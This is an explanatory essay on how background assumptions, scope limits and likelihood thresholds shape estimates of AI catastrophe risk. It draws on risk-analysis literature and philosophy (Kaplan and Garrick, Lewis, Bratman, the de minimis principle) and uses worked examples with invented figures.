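# Which background assumptions may risk analysts take for granted when estimating AI risks?

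## What does a risk estimate take for granted?

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a stated harm, such as human extinction or a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. Forecasters, researchers, AI companies and governments make such estimates, usually to help someone decide whether to release a model, fund a line of research or pass a law. Every estimate depends on background assumptions. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, for example, has already assumed a good deal about how capable AI systems will become and when, who will control them, and how governments will respond. With different assumptions and the same evidence, the forecaster might have arrived at 20% or 1%.

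Such assumptions are *background premises*, meaning that the estimate depends on them but none of them is the harm in question. Analysts treat some as settled and others as uncertain, and that choice can change the estimate tenfold. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors faced the same choice decades ago, and much of the standard vocabulary comes from them.

### Risk relative to an observer

A risk estimate is a conditional probability, $P(H \mid K)$, or "the probability of $H$ given $K$", where $H$ is the harm and $K$ is everything the analyst already knows or assumes. "The risk is 5%" is shorthand that omits $K$.

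Professional risk analysts accept that a probability is conditional on what the assessor knows. *Risk Analysis* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018), a statement of principles written for the Society for Risk Analysis, writes the probability of an event $A$ as $P(A \mid K)$, where $K$ is the assessor's knowledge. It explains that giving an event a probability of 0.1 means being as unsure of it as of drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten.

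The same relativity runs through an older and widely used definition. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, took a risk analysis to be the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a table. Each row holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

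$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

The nuclear power industry and its American regulator in particular adopted this definition, according to the US National Research Council's *Appendix I* (2014), a primer on assessing reactor risks.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that the probabilities in a risk estimate depend on who is estimating, because risk is "relative to the observer". They give a case from Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in, the man would say of course not. Anyone who knew about the snake would say the opposite, and neither would have miscalculated. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the idea of an absolute risk behind the perceived ones, because every attempt to identify it led to somebody else's perceived risk.

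Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically, so risk is not a matter of taste. They are applying a view of probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom they quote. He held that a probability depends on "the entire background of other propositions" that a reasoner takes into account, and that two reasoners with the same total background must reach the same number.

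They were writing about knowledge and evidence, though, and the man with the mailbox lacks a fact. They do not discuss someone who has no information about snakes either way and assumes the mailbox is empty so that the analysis can proceed, which is closer to what an AI forecaster often has to do. Jaynes's wording covers this case, since a reasoner can take a proposition into account without knowing it to be true, and later analysts made the idea partly explicit. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists another triplet beside the one from 1981, $(C', Q, K)$, where $C'$ is some specified consequences, $Q$ is a measure of uncertainty about them, and $K$ is the background knowledge that supports both, including a judgment of how strong that knowledge is. In their statement of principles, Aven and colleagues also want analysts to describe the knowledge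 behind a probability, and they mention lists of assumptions as one way to do it.

If $K$ includes assumptions as well as evidence, two analysts with all the same evidence can still report different risks, because one of them assumes something that the other does not.

### Evidence, assumptions and scope

We can divide $K$ into three parts. *Evidence* is what the analyst has observed or can look up, such as test results and incident records. *Assumptions* are premises the analyst adopts without proof, for instance that a company's safeguards will work as well in public use as they did in testing. *Limits of scope* restrict the question, typically to a period ("before 2040") or a kind of harm.

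Nuclear analysts divide their uncertainties along roughly these lines. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into a model, such as how often a component fails. Analysts estimate these from data, which are often scarce, and express the remaining doubt as a probability distribution. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way to represent something, such as how the seals of a reactor's coolant pump behave once they lose cooling. Analysts typically assume an answer, then check how much other answers would change the result. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the model omits, which may include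 earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. Drouin and colleagues concede that there is no sharp line between parameter and model uncertainty.

Evidence, assumptions and scope go wrong in different ways. An analyst can misread evidence or have too little of it, and an assumption can be false. A limit of scope is neither true nor false, because it only defines what the estimate covers, but a reader can forget it. A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis gives the simplest definition of risk as the probability that a system fails in a given time frame, and without the time frame such a probability means very little. A reactor study that leaves out earthquakes can be a good study of everything else, but anyone who quotes its result as the whole risk of a meltdown has in effect assumed that no earthquake will happen.

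The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose an analyst expects powerful AI around 2050 and estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2035. Her estimate will be tiny because nearly all the danger she foresees comes after 2035, so it doesn't show that she thinks the technology is safe.

The harm $H$ needs to be chosen with the same care, because even its definition can carry assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes among human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in material comfort but lose any meaningful influence over civilization's future. The paper defines extinction as the point at which no living human remains, so a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. An analyst who wants to count that population as extinct needs explicit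 biological and technological assumptions.

Analysts state some of their premises and leave others tacit. Sienicki and Sienicki state that they do not assume anyone will necessarily build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), and they treat arguments about autonomous or power-seeking systems as conditional on systems having those properties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary of risk terms, quoted by Kearney (2014), defines an assumption as "a decision or judgment" made while developing a model or analysis. Stated premises fit this definition, but tacit ones fit it poorly because often nobody decided to make them.

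The US National Academies give an example from pollution control. Before analysts can assess the danger from chlorine compounds, somebody has to define the hazard. It could be a narrow class such as dioxins, or thousands of organochlorines together, in which case chlorine itself becomes the risk to assess. This choice matters a great deal to the chemical industry, but a reader of the finished assessment may never notice that anyone made it.

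Leaving background assumptions unstated does little harm in everyday talk. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) point out that people call the risk of a plane crash very low without mentioning any evidence. They hold that the context then determines which evidence is meant, usually whatever the speaker has. Listeners can understand such claims as long as they share most of the speaker's background.

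AI expert surveys are harder to interpret because respondents may make different background assumptions. Two experts might both put the chance of catastrophe this century at 10%, though one assumes that governments will intervene after the first serious accident and the other assumes they won't. The first expert presumably thinks the technology is much more dangerous, since their estimate is still 10% despite the expected intervention.

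### Fixing a premise and weighing it

An analyst who has noticed a background premise $B$ can do one of two things with it. *Fixing* the premise means treating it as true throughout the estimate, so that the possibility of its being false gets no weight. *Weighing* it means giving it a probability and averaging the risk over the case where it is true and the case where it is false. The rule for the averaging is the law of total probability:

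$$P(H \mid K) = P(H \mid B, K)\,P(B \mid K) + P(H \mid \text{not } B, K)\,P(\text{not } B \mid K)$$

The overall risk is the risk if the premise is true times the probability that it is true, plus the risk if the premise is false times the probability that it is false. If the premise has more than two possible versions, the sum has one term for each, and the versions must cover every possibility without overlapping.

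Suppose, using invented figures, that powerful AI has a 30% chance of coming soon, meaning within some agreed number of years. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe is 20% if it comes soon and 2% if it comes later or never.

| Case | Probability of the case | Probability of catastrophe in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI comes soon | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Powerful AI comes late | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
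| Both cases together | 100% | | 7.4% |

Weighing the premise gives 7.4%. Fixing "soon" gives 20%, and fixing "late" gives 2%.

Three analysts who agree on every figure in the table can still report different risks. One weighs early and late arrival by their probabilities and reports 7.4%, another assumes early arrival and reports 20%, and a third assumes late arrival and reports 2%. The tenfold gap between the last two comes only from their assumptions about arrival, but a reader who saw just the headline numbers would conclude that the experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

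The figures of 20% and 2% are correct as *conditional estimates*, which give the probability of harm if certain premises are true. The figure of 7.4% is an *overall estimate*, which gives the probability of harm after the analyst has weighed the disputed premises. Presenting one kind as the other is an error, and its size depends on the numbers. An analyst can assume a premise without believing it. A planner may work out what follows from an early arrival while thinking it unlikely, just as an architect plans escape routes for a fire she does not expect.

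If the two conditional estimates stay fixed, the overall estimate in the example is 2% plus 18 percentage points times the probability of "soon". An analyst who put that probability at 60% instead of 30% would get 12.8%. Weighing therefore leaves plenty of room for disagreement, but it lets others see where analysts disagree.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed something very like weighing in response to a criticism of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 American report on nuclear accidents. Critics had argued that any list of scenarios is finite, so the real danger might be one that nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a row to the table for "other" scenarios and asking what probability to assign it, given that no such scenario had occurred so far. An analyst who reports the total risk without that row has fixed the premise that the list is complete. Including the row lets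 the analyst state a probability that the premise is false.

An analyst cannot weigh every premise, however. The 30% for "soon" also rests on $K$, perhaps on the premises that chip factories keep running and that no great war breaks out. The analyst could weigh those premises too, but the probabilities needed to do so would rest on further premises. Every estimate therefore holds some premises fixed, and an "overall" estimate weighs only the premises that the analyst took to be in dispute.

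### Two views and a test case

On the *context view*, the purpose, audience and shared assumptions of an inquiry determine which premises an analyst may take for granted. A group that meets to plan for an early arrival of powerful AI may assume that it will arrive early, even if the probability is only 30%, because its members came to discuss that case.

On the *threshold view*, an analyst may fix a premise only if its probability is above a stated level. If the level is 95%, neither "soon" at 30% nor "late" at 70% qualifies, so the analyst has to weigh both.

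Both names are labels coined for this discussion, and neither is an established term in risk analysis.

The two views differ most visibly over *AI timelines*, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as matching human professionals at most tasks. Forecasters' dates differ by decades, so the question isn't settled. If such systems arrive early, researchers have less time to learn how to control them and legislators have less time to write rules, which could explain a gap like the one between 20% and 2%. Timelines are also easier to put numbers on than a premise such as "governments will respond sensibly", so an analyst who would rather weigh several possibilities than assume one can give each date a probability. Even so, a safety team writing its plan for the next two years may see little point in factoring in the possibility that powerful AI arrives in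 2070.

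## Can context settle which premises are fixed?

The context view borrows from *contextualism*, a position in the philosophy of language on which the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, gives the example of someone who says that every glass is empty, so it is time for another round. The speaker is ignoring nearly all the glasses in the world, but nobody at the table would call the remark false. A contextualist about risk holds that "the risk is 20%" is likewise about the possibilities the speaker and audience have in mind, and can be true of those even if it would be false of a wider set.

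Philosophers do not seem to have applied contextualism directly to estimates of AI risk, so the view has to be assembled from work on knowledge, planning and risk in general. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne come closest, with a remark in their reply to critics of their argument about how humanity might survive powerful AI. They think "existential risk" has no uniquely correct meaning and that different precise definitions suit different purposes. On that view, an analyst's purpose can settle which harm to estimate. Contextualism goes further by also letting the purpose settle what the analyst assumes about the world.

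### How a context narrows the possibilities

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an account of shared assumptions that fits a planning meeting well. *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* explains that, on this account, accepting a proposition means treating it as true for one reason or another. The *common ground* of a conversation is whatever all the participants accept for its purposes, provided that they all believe they all accept it, all believe that they all believe this, and so on. The *context set* contains the possible situations compatible with the common ground.

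Suppose a safety team agrees to accept, for one afternoon, that powerful AI will come soon. Every situation in which it comes late drops out of the context set, and the team's risk estimate is the probability of harm among the situations that remain. If $E$ is the team's evidence and $C$ is the context set, then

$$P(H \mid E, C) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } C \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)}$$

With the figures from the two-timeline example, the team divides 6% by 30% and gets 20%, while a team that has the same $E$ but accepts late arrival gets 2%.

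The formula is ordinary conditional probability. Contextualism adds only that the conversation can supply $C$, so a speaker need not state it. But the division also removes $P(C \mid E)$ from the answer, so a listener who hears "20%" can't tell whether the team thinks early arrival is nearly certain or very unlikely.

Ebert and colleagues come close to the context view in their account of everyday risk talk, where each claim in effect has a slot for evidence that the context fills. They don't argue for this at length, since the meaning of such sentences isn't their main concern. The context view also has to put assumptions in the slot. This is a real extension of their account because agreeing to assume that AI will arrive early, unlike gaining evidence, teaches a team nothing about when it will arrive.

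A person may have practical reasons to assume something she hasn't learned. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is equally relevant. A person can accept things she doesn't believe, and can leave things she does believe out of her reasoning. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from belief, and also from mere supposition or pretence, because people act on what they accept. A member of the safety team might accept early arrival when choosing which experiments to start this month, and decline to accept it an hour later when deciding whether to pay into her pension.

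The argument starts from Bratman's (1999) description, in the reprinted essay, of human planners as agents with limited resources who need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. They make partial plans and fill them in as they go. A team would never finish its plan if it reopened the question of timelines whenever it assigned a task, so it has a good practical reason to hold the premise fixed for a while. That is a reason to make the assumption while planning, but it doesn't give anyone outside the meeting a reason to think that the risk is 20%.

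### Lewis's rules for ignoring possibilities

Lewis was writing about knowledge rather than risk. By the definition Salow quotes from him, a person knows that P if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that the people attributing the knowledge are "properly ignoring". As Piazza and Dolcini describe the theory, Lewis gives rules for which possibilities speakers may properly ignore, and this set grows or shrinks from one conversation to another.

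Several of the rules are permissive. The Rule of Reliability ordinarily lets people ignore the possibility that perception, memory or testimony has failed them. The Rules of Method let them assume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation of their evidence is the true one. The Rule of Conservatism lets them ignore what everyone around them ignores, if it is common knowledge that everyone does. Any of these permissions can lapse when there is reason for doubt. AI forecasters probably rely heavily on Conservatism. For example, few mention that the world's chip factories might stop working next year, and their readers don't expect them to.

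Other rules forbid ignoring certain possibilities. Under the Rule of Actuality, nobody may properly ignore the possibility that is actually the case. If powerful AI will in fact arrive late, a team that ignores late arrival breaks this rule even if all its evidence pointed to early arrival. The rule makes sense in a theory of knowledge, since nobody can know something false. It is much less useful as advice, because forecasters can't check whether they are obeying it until the outcome is known.

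The Rule of Belief matters most for the context view. In its first, rough version, people may not ignore a possibility that the would-be knower believes to be the case, or ought to believe on the evidence. Lewis then restates the rule in terms of degrees, so that a possibility is relevant if the would-be knower gives it a sufficiently high degree of belief, or ought to. He says that how high is sufficient may depend on what is at stake. When error would be especially disastrous, people may properly ignore few possibilities, and even quite a low degree of belief can be enough. His example is a jury, which has to take seriously doubts that would be idle in casual talk.

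Under this rule, the team in the planning meeting can't properly ignore late arrival, because its own figures make late arrival 70% likely and the subject is catastrophe. A second team couldn't properly ignore early arrival either, at 30%. So the best-known set of contextualist rules already contains a test of likelihood, and in the standard example that test rules out the assumptions the context view was supposed to allow.

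An analyst might try to avoid the rule by dividing a likely possibility into unlikely pieces. Late arrival, for example, could be split into seventy years with a probability of 1% each, which may look small enough to ignore. To handle cases like this, Lewis compares the degree of belief with a standard that depends on how specific the possibility is, so a very specific possibility can be relevant even at a low probability. His Rule of Resemblance also helps, because a speaker who may not ignore one possibility may not ignore another that saliently resembles it, as arrival in 2061 resembles arrival in 2062.

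The team can still plan on the premise that powerful AI will come soon and compute the 20%. Lewis's rules apply to claims to know, and nobody at the meeting claims to know that the premise is true. They accept it in Bratman's sense, which does not require believing it. But they would be wrong to tell others "the risk is 20%" as though they were in a position to dismiss late arrival.

### Which possibilities are remote?

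Analysts can use criteria other than probability to decide what they may ignore. Gardiner, in *Relevance and Risk*, develops a *relevant alternatives* framework, which asks whether the evidence deals with every alternative worth taking seriously rather than how probable it makes the conclusion. In her example, Bertie, an experienced birdwatcher in Appalachia, identifies a red-shouldered hawk. He can tell it from a broad-winged hawk by counting the white bands on its tail. If a sceptic objects that the bird might be a sophisticated robot, Bertie may reply "Don't be silly". Newla, a beginner who never learned to count the bands, can't dismiss the suggestion that the bird is a broad-winged hawk in the same way.

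Gardiner places a threshold between the alternatives a thinker must deal with and the remoter ones she may ignore. The threshold moves outward as mistakes become more serious. Evidence rarely eliminates an alternative completely. For example, a red-tailed hawk with painted feathers would also fool Bertie. So Gardiner says that evidence *addresses* an alternative if, once the thinker has divided the alternative into narrower versions, the evidence eliminates every version close enough to matter.

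The alternative to early arrival is late arrival, which could happen if, for example, research stalls, governments restrict large training runs, or a war cuts off the supply of chips. The evidence doesn't eliminate any of these possibilities, so a forecaster who wants to assume early arrival would have to show that all of them are remote. A war might be remote, depending on the year and on whom one asks, but it is hard to see how a slowdown in research could be as far-fetched as a robot hawk.

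To apply the framework, an analyst needs a way to rank possibilities by remoteness. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) describes two accounts from the philosophy of risk that do this without probability, alongside the standard probabilistic account. On Duncan Pritchard's *modal account*, a bad event is high risk if it happens in some possible world very similar to the actual one, so that little would have to change for it to occur. On the *normalcy account*, introduced by Ebert and colleagues, a bad event is high risk if, given the evidence, it would need no special explanation. For example, if a reliable train runs on time and a woman left the office early enough to catch it, her missing it would need an explanation, so the risk is low.

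Pritchard motivates the modal account with two bombs. The first goes off if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The second goes off if a hopeless horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, a weak football team beats Manchester United by ten goals and the Queen breaks into Polish during a speech. Pritchard stipulates odds of fourteen million to one for both bombs but judges the lottery bomb far riskier, because only a few balls have to fall differently for it to go off. When Ebert and colleagues put the cases to 105 people, they tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the two risks equal. Ebert and colleagues also doubt the stipulated odds. They put the second bomb's chance nearer to one in 125 billion, based on a bookmaker's odds for a similar football result.

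The modal account has trouble when the analyst doesn't know the facts. Suppose two neighbours are about to drill into the walls of similar old houses, with the same evidence about asbestos, and only one wall contains any. O'Sullivan and Mace point out that on the modal account the neighbour whose wall contains asbestos faces the greatest possible risk and the other a lower one, although both ought to take the same precautions. Pritchard replies that the actual risk can differ from a reasonable assessment of it. The philosopher Martin Smith objects that nobody can then judge the risk to be low without first judging that the wall contains no asbestos, and whether it does was the original question. An AI forecaster is in the same position, because she would need to know roughly how things will turn out before she could say which outcomes were remote.

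*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* raises this problem for both accounts. An analyst who uses either has to rank an outcome against many other possibilities, whereas the probabilistic account requires only the outcome's probability or a range for it. The paper's second objection concerns change. Some technologies radically transform the world, which by definition makes it very unlike the present one, so the modal account would rate any transformative outcome as low risk. The paper remarks that people who worry about AI safety would hardly accept this as a reason to stop worrying.

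This second objection seems hasty. In Pritchard's account, how close a possibility is depends on how much would have to change for the event to happen, and a small change can have enormous effects. The lottery bomb would devastate a city if a few balls fell differently, and he counts that as a close possibility. An AI catastrophe could be close in the same way, if one careless decision would be enough. The objection from uncertainty is harder to answer, because nobody knows how small the necessary change would be.

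*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* also has an argument about severity. If two possible disasters are equally probable and equally bad, but one is more distant or less normal, that one is the smaller risk on both rival accounts. It can still be the smaller risk if it is slightly worse than the other, so someone who relied on either account would sometimes guard against the lesser of two equally probable harms. This looks like a good reason to keep probability in the analysis when choosing precautions against AI.

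The normalcy account faces a further difficulty with AI because people disagree about what would need explaining. Vredenburgh observes that debates about AI and existential risk usually start from the background assumption that humanity will survive, and then ask how catastrophe could happen. Cappelen and colleagues instead start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and look for ways it might not. People who start from the first assumption think extinction would need a special explanation, while people who start from the second might think survival would. Ranking by normalcy would reproduce this disagreement without helping to resolve it.

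Philosophers are still revising these accounts. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, reinterprets the normalcy account to answer criticisms, including that risks ought to add up. O'Sullivan and Mace would keep all three accounts because they think the concept of risk takes different forms in different contexts. If they are right, context affects how people rank possibilities as well as which ones they consider, which goes beyond what the context view supposes.

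### Do analysts who report 2% and 20% disagree?

One analyst might advise an AI laboratory's emergency planners, who have agreed to assume early arrival, and report a 20% risk of catastrophe. Another might work on a national infrastructure study whose sponsors assume late arrival, and report a 2% risk. On the context view, both reports can be true, and the analysts may not disagree.

To find out, one can ask each of them to estimate the risk under the other's assumption. If he also says 20% for early arrival and she also says 2% for late arrival, they agree about how dangerous AI is in each case. If he says 4% for early arrival, they disagree by a factor of five about how dangerous AI is in that case, which the published figures didn't show. Even if they agree on both figures, they could disagree about how likely early arrival is.

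A critic will say that this explains away the disagreement too easily. Suppose both analysts appear before a parliamentary committee that has to decide whether to license large AI models. The committee can't issue a licence that is strict in one context and lax in another. If she says 20% and he says 2%, its members will think they have heard contradictory testimony, and "it's true in my context" would be a weak defence.

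A contextualist can reply that the committee room is a new context, where neither assumption is common ground, so both analysts have to restate their estimates for that audience. If they share all the figures in the two-timeline example, they should both say 7.4%. If they don't, the committee will learn where they differ. I think this answers the objection for analysts who are present and willing to recompute. It does little for people who read an estimate in a newspaper, because they can't ask what the analyst was assuming and have probably never heard of the meeting where she agreed to assume it.

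*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster has three known ways to convince a sceptic (induction, deduction and subjective estimation), and that each works only if both already agree on some basic assumptions about the world that neither can prove. The essay objects to using these probabilities in public policy, where governments have to persuade people who may not share the forecasters' assumptions, but not to forecasting inside universities or companies.

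Even specialists sometimes have to restate the context. Rory Svarc had defended the prospects of *alignment*, which means giving AI systems goals compatible with human values. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues stressed that their low estimate of alignment's chances was conditional on somebody developing extremely powerful AI. A reader who took the estimate as unconditional would have missed the possibility that nobody ever builds such systems.

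### What a sentence means and what an analyst may assume

Contextualism about risk is a view about meaning. On this view, "the risk is 20%", spoken at the planning meeting, is true if the probability of catastrophe given the team's assumptions is 20%. The context view is that the team is permitted to make those assumptions. A person can accept either view and reject the other. Someone might think that "risk" always refers to the overall probability and still let planners assume early arrival, as long as they call the result conditional. Someone else might agree that the team's sentence is true but think the team was reckless to make those assumptions.

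The evidence for the two claims also differs. How people talk about plane crashes can be evidence that the contextual slot Ebert and colleagues describe exists, but it can't show that an analyst is entitled to fill the slot with whatever suits a client. Bratman's argument is about permission, since he asks what it is reasonable to accept. Lewis combines the two by including the word "properly" in his account of when it is true to say that someone knows something.

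One complaint about the context view is that it lets whoever commissions a study choose its answer. Suppose an AI company hires consultants to estimate the risk from a new model and tells them to assume that its safeguards will hold in public use, and they report a very low figure. This isn't a problem for contextualism as a claim about meaning, because the figure may well be correct on that assumption. The complaint is that the company shouldn't have been free to choose the assumption.

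Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, distinguishes two kinds of rationality that help explain what has gone wrong. Kim argues that a decision-maker frames a problem by adopting a goal and some evidential assumptions, which determine what counts as relevant. In his example of a bad framing, John chooses between two bets with the single goal of making as much money as possible, and so ignores the possibility of physical pain. Given that goal, John's indifference between the bets is rational, which Kim calls *first-order* rationality. But if John asked which goal to adopt, he would see that a broader goal that also took pain into account could never leave him worse off by his own standards. John is therefore *second-order* irrational.

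The consultants' report could be faultless in the first-order sense, with sound arithmetic and coherent premises. The fault would lie in the company's choice of assumptions. Kim's distinction lets a critic criticize that choice without claiming to have found an error in the calculation.

But this gives the critic little basis for criticizing the company. Kim rejects a general duty to deliberate about one's own framing, because that deliberation would itself have to be examined, and so on without end. He also doubts that there are substantive requirements on which goals to adopt. And while John harms himself by his own standards, the company may benefit greatly from a low figure if other people bear most of the risk. A company that wants a reassuring number and gets one may be rational at both levels.

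The Rule of Belief restricts the company more firmly. It covers what a person ought to believe as well as what she does believe, so if the evidence gives the safeguards a fair chance of failing, the company can't make that possibility irrelevant by leaving it out of the contract. Rules against manipulation might apply in cases that this rule doesn't cover. But both restrictions would come from outside the context the company has set up, so a defender of the context view who appeals to them concedes that context alone doesn't settle what an analyst may fix.

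### When somebody mentions another possibility

Lewis's Rule of Attention causes the opposite problem. Once somebody raises a possibility and the others attend to it, it counts as relevant, however far-fetched, because they are no longer ignoring it. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* calls the result *elusiveness*, meaning that people lose knowledge when they attend to possibilities of error that they can't eliminate. The paper treats it as the most central part of Lewis's theory of knowledge.

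In risk analysis, this seems open to abuse. If every scenario became relevant as soon as someone mentioned it, a lobbyist who disliked an estimate could keep raising exotic scenarios and make the analysts start again each time, and an honest sceptic could do the same by accident.

One reply is that people can attend to a possibility without giving up an assumption that excludes it. The chair of the planning meeting can say "Yes, it may well come late, but today we're planning for the case where it doesn't". The participants have then attended to late arrival and still accept early arrival for the purpose of the meeting. Stalnaker's definition of common ground allows for this. But an assumption is common ground only if everyone accepts it, so early arrival stops being common ground if one participant refuses. The reply therefore fails for published estimates, because among thousands of readers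 somebody will always refuse.

A better reply is that a single possibility the analyst hasn't ruled out can defeat a claim to know, but it changes a probability estimate only in proportion to its own probability. Suppose an analyst's overall estimate is 7.4%, and a sceptic mentions a scenario she had overlooked. If the scenario has a probability of 0.1% and makes catastrophe certain, adding it raises her estimate to about 7.5%. The sceptic who mentions late arrival to the planning team has a much larger effect, lowering the estimate from 20% to 7.4%. That effect is justified because late arrival has a probability of 70%.

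So an analyst needn't treat everything somebody mentions as equally relevant, but she can't dismiss a possibility just because it is improbable. If her estimate had been 0.01% instead of 7.4%, the same overlooked scenario would have raised it elevenfold, to about 0.11%.

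## Can a likelihood threshold settle it?

The threshold view replaces the agreement of a meeting with a number. An analyst may fix a premise $B$ if

$$P(B \mid K) \geq t$$

where $t$ is a level she has chosen in advance, such as 95%. A company that wants a reassuring figure can't get round this rule by writing a doubtful premise into a consultant's contract, because the premise still has to be likely.

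Philosophers have a similar rule for belief. According to the *Lockean thesis*, it is rational to believe a proposition if and only if its probability is high enough. Anyone who thinks people may reason from whatever they rationally believe will find the threshold view natural.

Under the *de minimis principle* in risk management, analysts rank the bad things that could happen by probability, disregard those below some small cut-off and study the rest in full. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, describes the aim as avoiding wasted effort on insignificant risks. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, traces the name to a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. According to Ebert and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to apply the principle explicitly, in the 1960s.

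Fixing $B$ means ignoring not-$B$, so a 95% threshold for premises lets analysts ignore possibilities that are up to 5% likely. Regulators often discuss much lower cut-offs, nearer one in a million. A regulator who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of death also knows how much risk she has left out, whereas an analyst who ignores a 5% chance that her premise is false can't know this until she asks how dangerous the world would be if it were false.

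### How far off can a likely premise put an estimate?

The size of the error follows from the law of total probability. Leaving out $K$ to keep the formula short, writing $P(B)$ as $1 - P(\text{not } B)$ and subtracting $P(H \mid B)$ from both sides gives

$$P(H) - P(H \mid B) = P(\text{not } B)\,\big[P(H \mid \text{not } B) - P(H \mid B)\big]$$

The error is the probability that the premise is false, multiplied by the difference the premise makes to the risk. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so the error cannot exceed $P(\text{not } B)$. An analyst who treats a premise with a probability of 95% as certain will be off by at most five percentage points.

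Five points can be enormous next to a small risk. Suppose an analyst wants the probability that somebody will use a new AI model in an attack that kills thousands of people. Her premise is that the model's safeguards will hold in public use, and she thinks this 95% likely. If they hold, the risk is 0.1%, and if they fail it is 20%. (All these figures are invented.) The overall estimate is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.095\%$$

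or about 1.1%. By fixing the premise she would report 0.1%, an eleventh of that. Her error would be only one percentage point, well inside the limit of five, but nearly all of the risk lies in the case she has ignored.

To keep the error below a tenth of the fixed estimate, she would need $P(\text{not } B) \times 19.9\%$ to be under 0.01%. That makes the premise at least 99.95% likely. The same calculation gives very different answers for other figures:

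| Risk if the premise is true | Risk if it is false | Overall estimate when the premise is 95% likely | Probability the premise needs for an error under a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 1.1% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.105% | 90% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 19.0% | 90% |

No single value of $t$ suits all four rows. A 95% threshold is far too lax for the first row and stricter than necessary for the other three.

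The first and last rows contain the same two risks in opposite order. A likelihood threshold limits how far fixing a premise can exaggerate the risk, but not how far it can understate it. Because $P(H)$ is at least $P(B) \times P(H \mid B)$, fixing an alarming premise that is 95% likely gives an estimate at most 1/0.95 times the overall risk, or about 5% too high in relative terms. But if safeguards were 95% likely to work, and the risk were 0.001% with working safeguards and 20% without them, assuming that they work would understate the overall risk about a thousandfold.

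Whether an elevenfold error matters depends on the risk limit of the person using the estimate. An official who would block the model at any risk above 5% would approve it at either 0.1% or 1.1%. But an official with a limit of 0.5% would wrongly approve it if the estimate was 0.1% and the true risk was 1.1%.

An analyst needs both $P(H \mid B)$ and $P(H \mid \text{not } B)$ to set the right threshold for a premise with the error formula. Once she has those two figures and $P(B)$, she can weigh the premise with one more line of arithmetic, so a threshold saves her work only when rough limits are enough. For example, if she has no idea how dangerous the world would be without working safeguards, she can assume the worst, that catastrophe would be certain. An estimate of 0.1% that assumes working safeguards will then be right to within a tenth only if that premise is about 99.99% likely. This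 standard is very demanding, but an analyst who can meet it doesn't need to study the case where the safeguards don't work.

### What happens when there are fifty premises?

An AI risk estimate rests on many premises, and each might pass the threshold even if all of them together do not. If fifty premises are independent and each is 99% likely, the probability that all are true is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. An analyst who takes all fifty for granted therefore has about a 39% chance of assuming something false, and her risk estimate could be off by as much as 39 percentage points. If the threshold is 95% and all fifty premises only just pass, the probability that all are true falls to about 8%.

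Real premises are rarely independent. A great war, for example, could disrupt chip supplies, research budgets and treaties all at once, so the premises about them would tend to be true or false together. That makes them more likely to all be true than if they were independent. If fifty premises each have a 99% probability, the probability that all of them are true could be as high as 99%, if they would only ever fail together, or as low as 50%, if no two could fail at once. Someone who knows only that each premise passed the test can't tell where in that range the probability lies.

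Writers on risk noticed the problem early. Whipple (1986), in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, thought the way multiple risks add up needed more attention if regulators were to adopt the de minimis approach widely. Mumpower warned that the level of risk a regulator actually ignores can, in some circumstances, differ greatly from the level she nominally ignores.

### Lotteries and checklists

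In the philosopher Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox*, the premises that pass the test can't all be true. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so under a 99% threshold an analyst may assume that it will lose. She may assume the same about every other ticket. If she does, she has assumed that no ticket will win, although she knows that one will.

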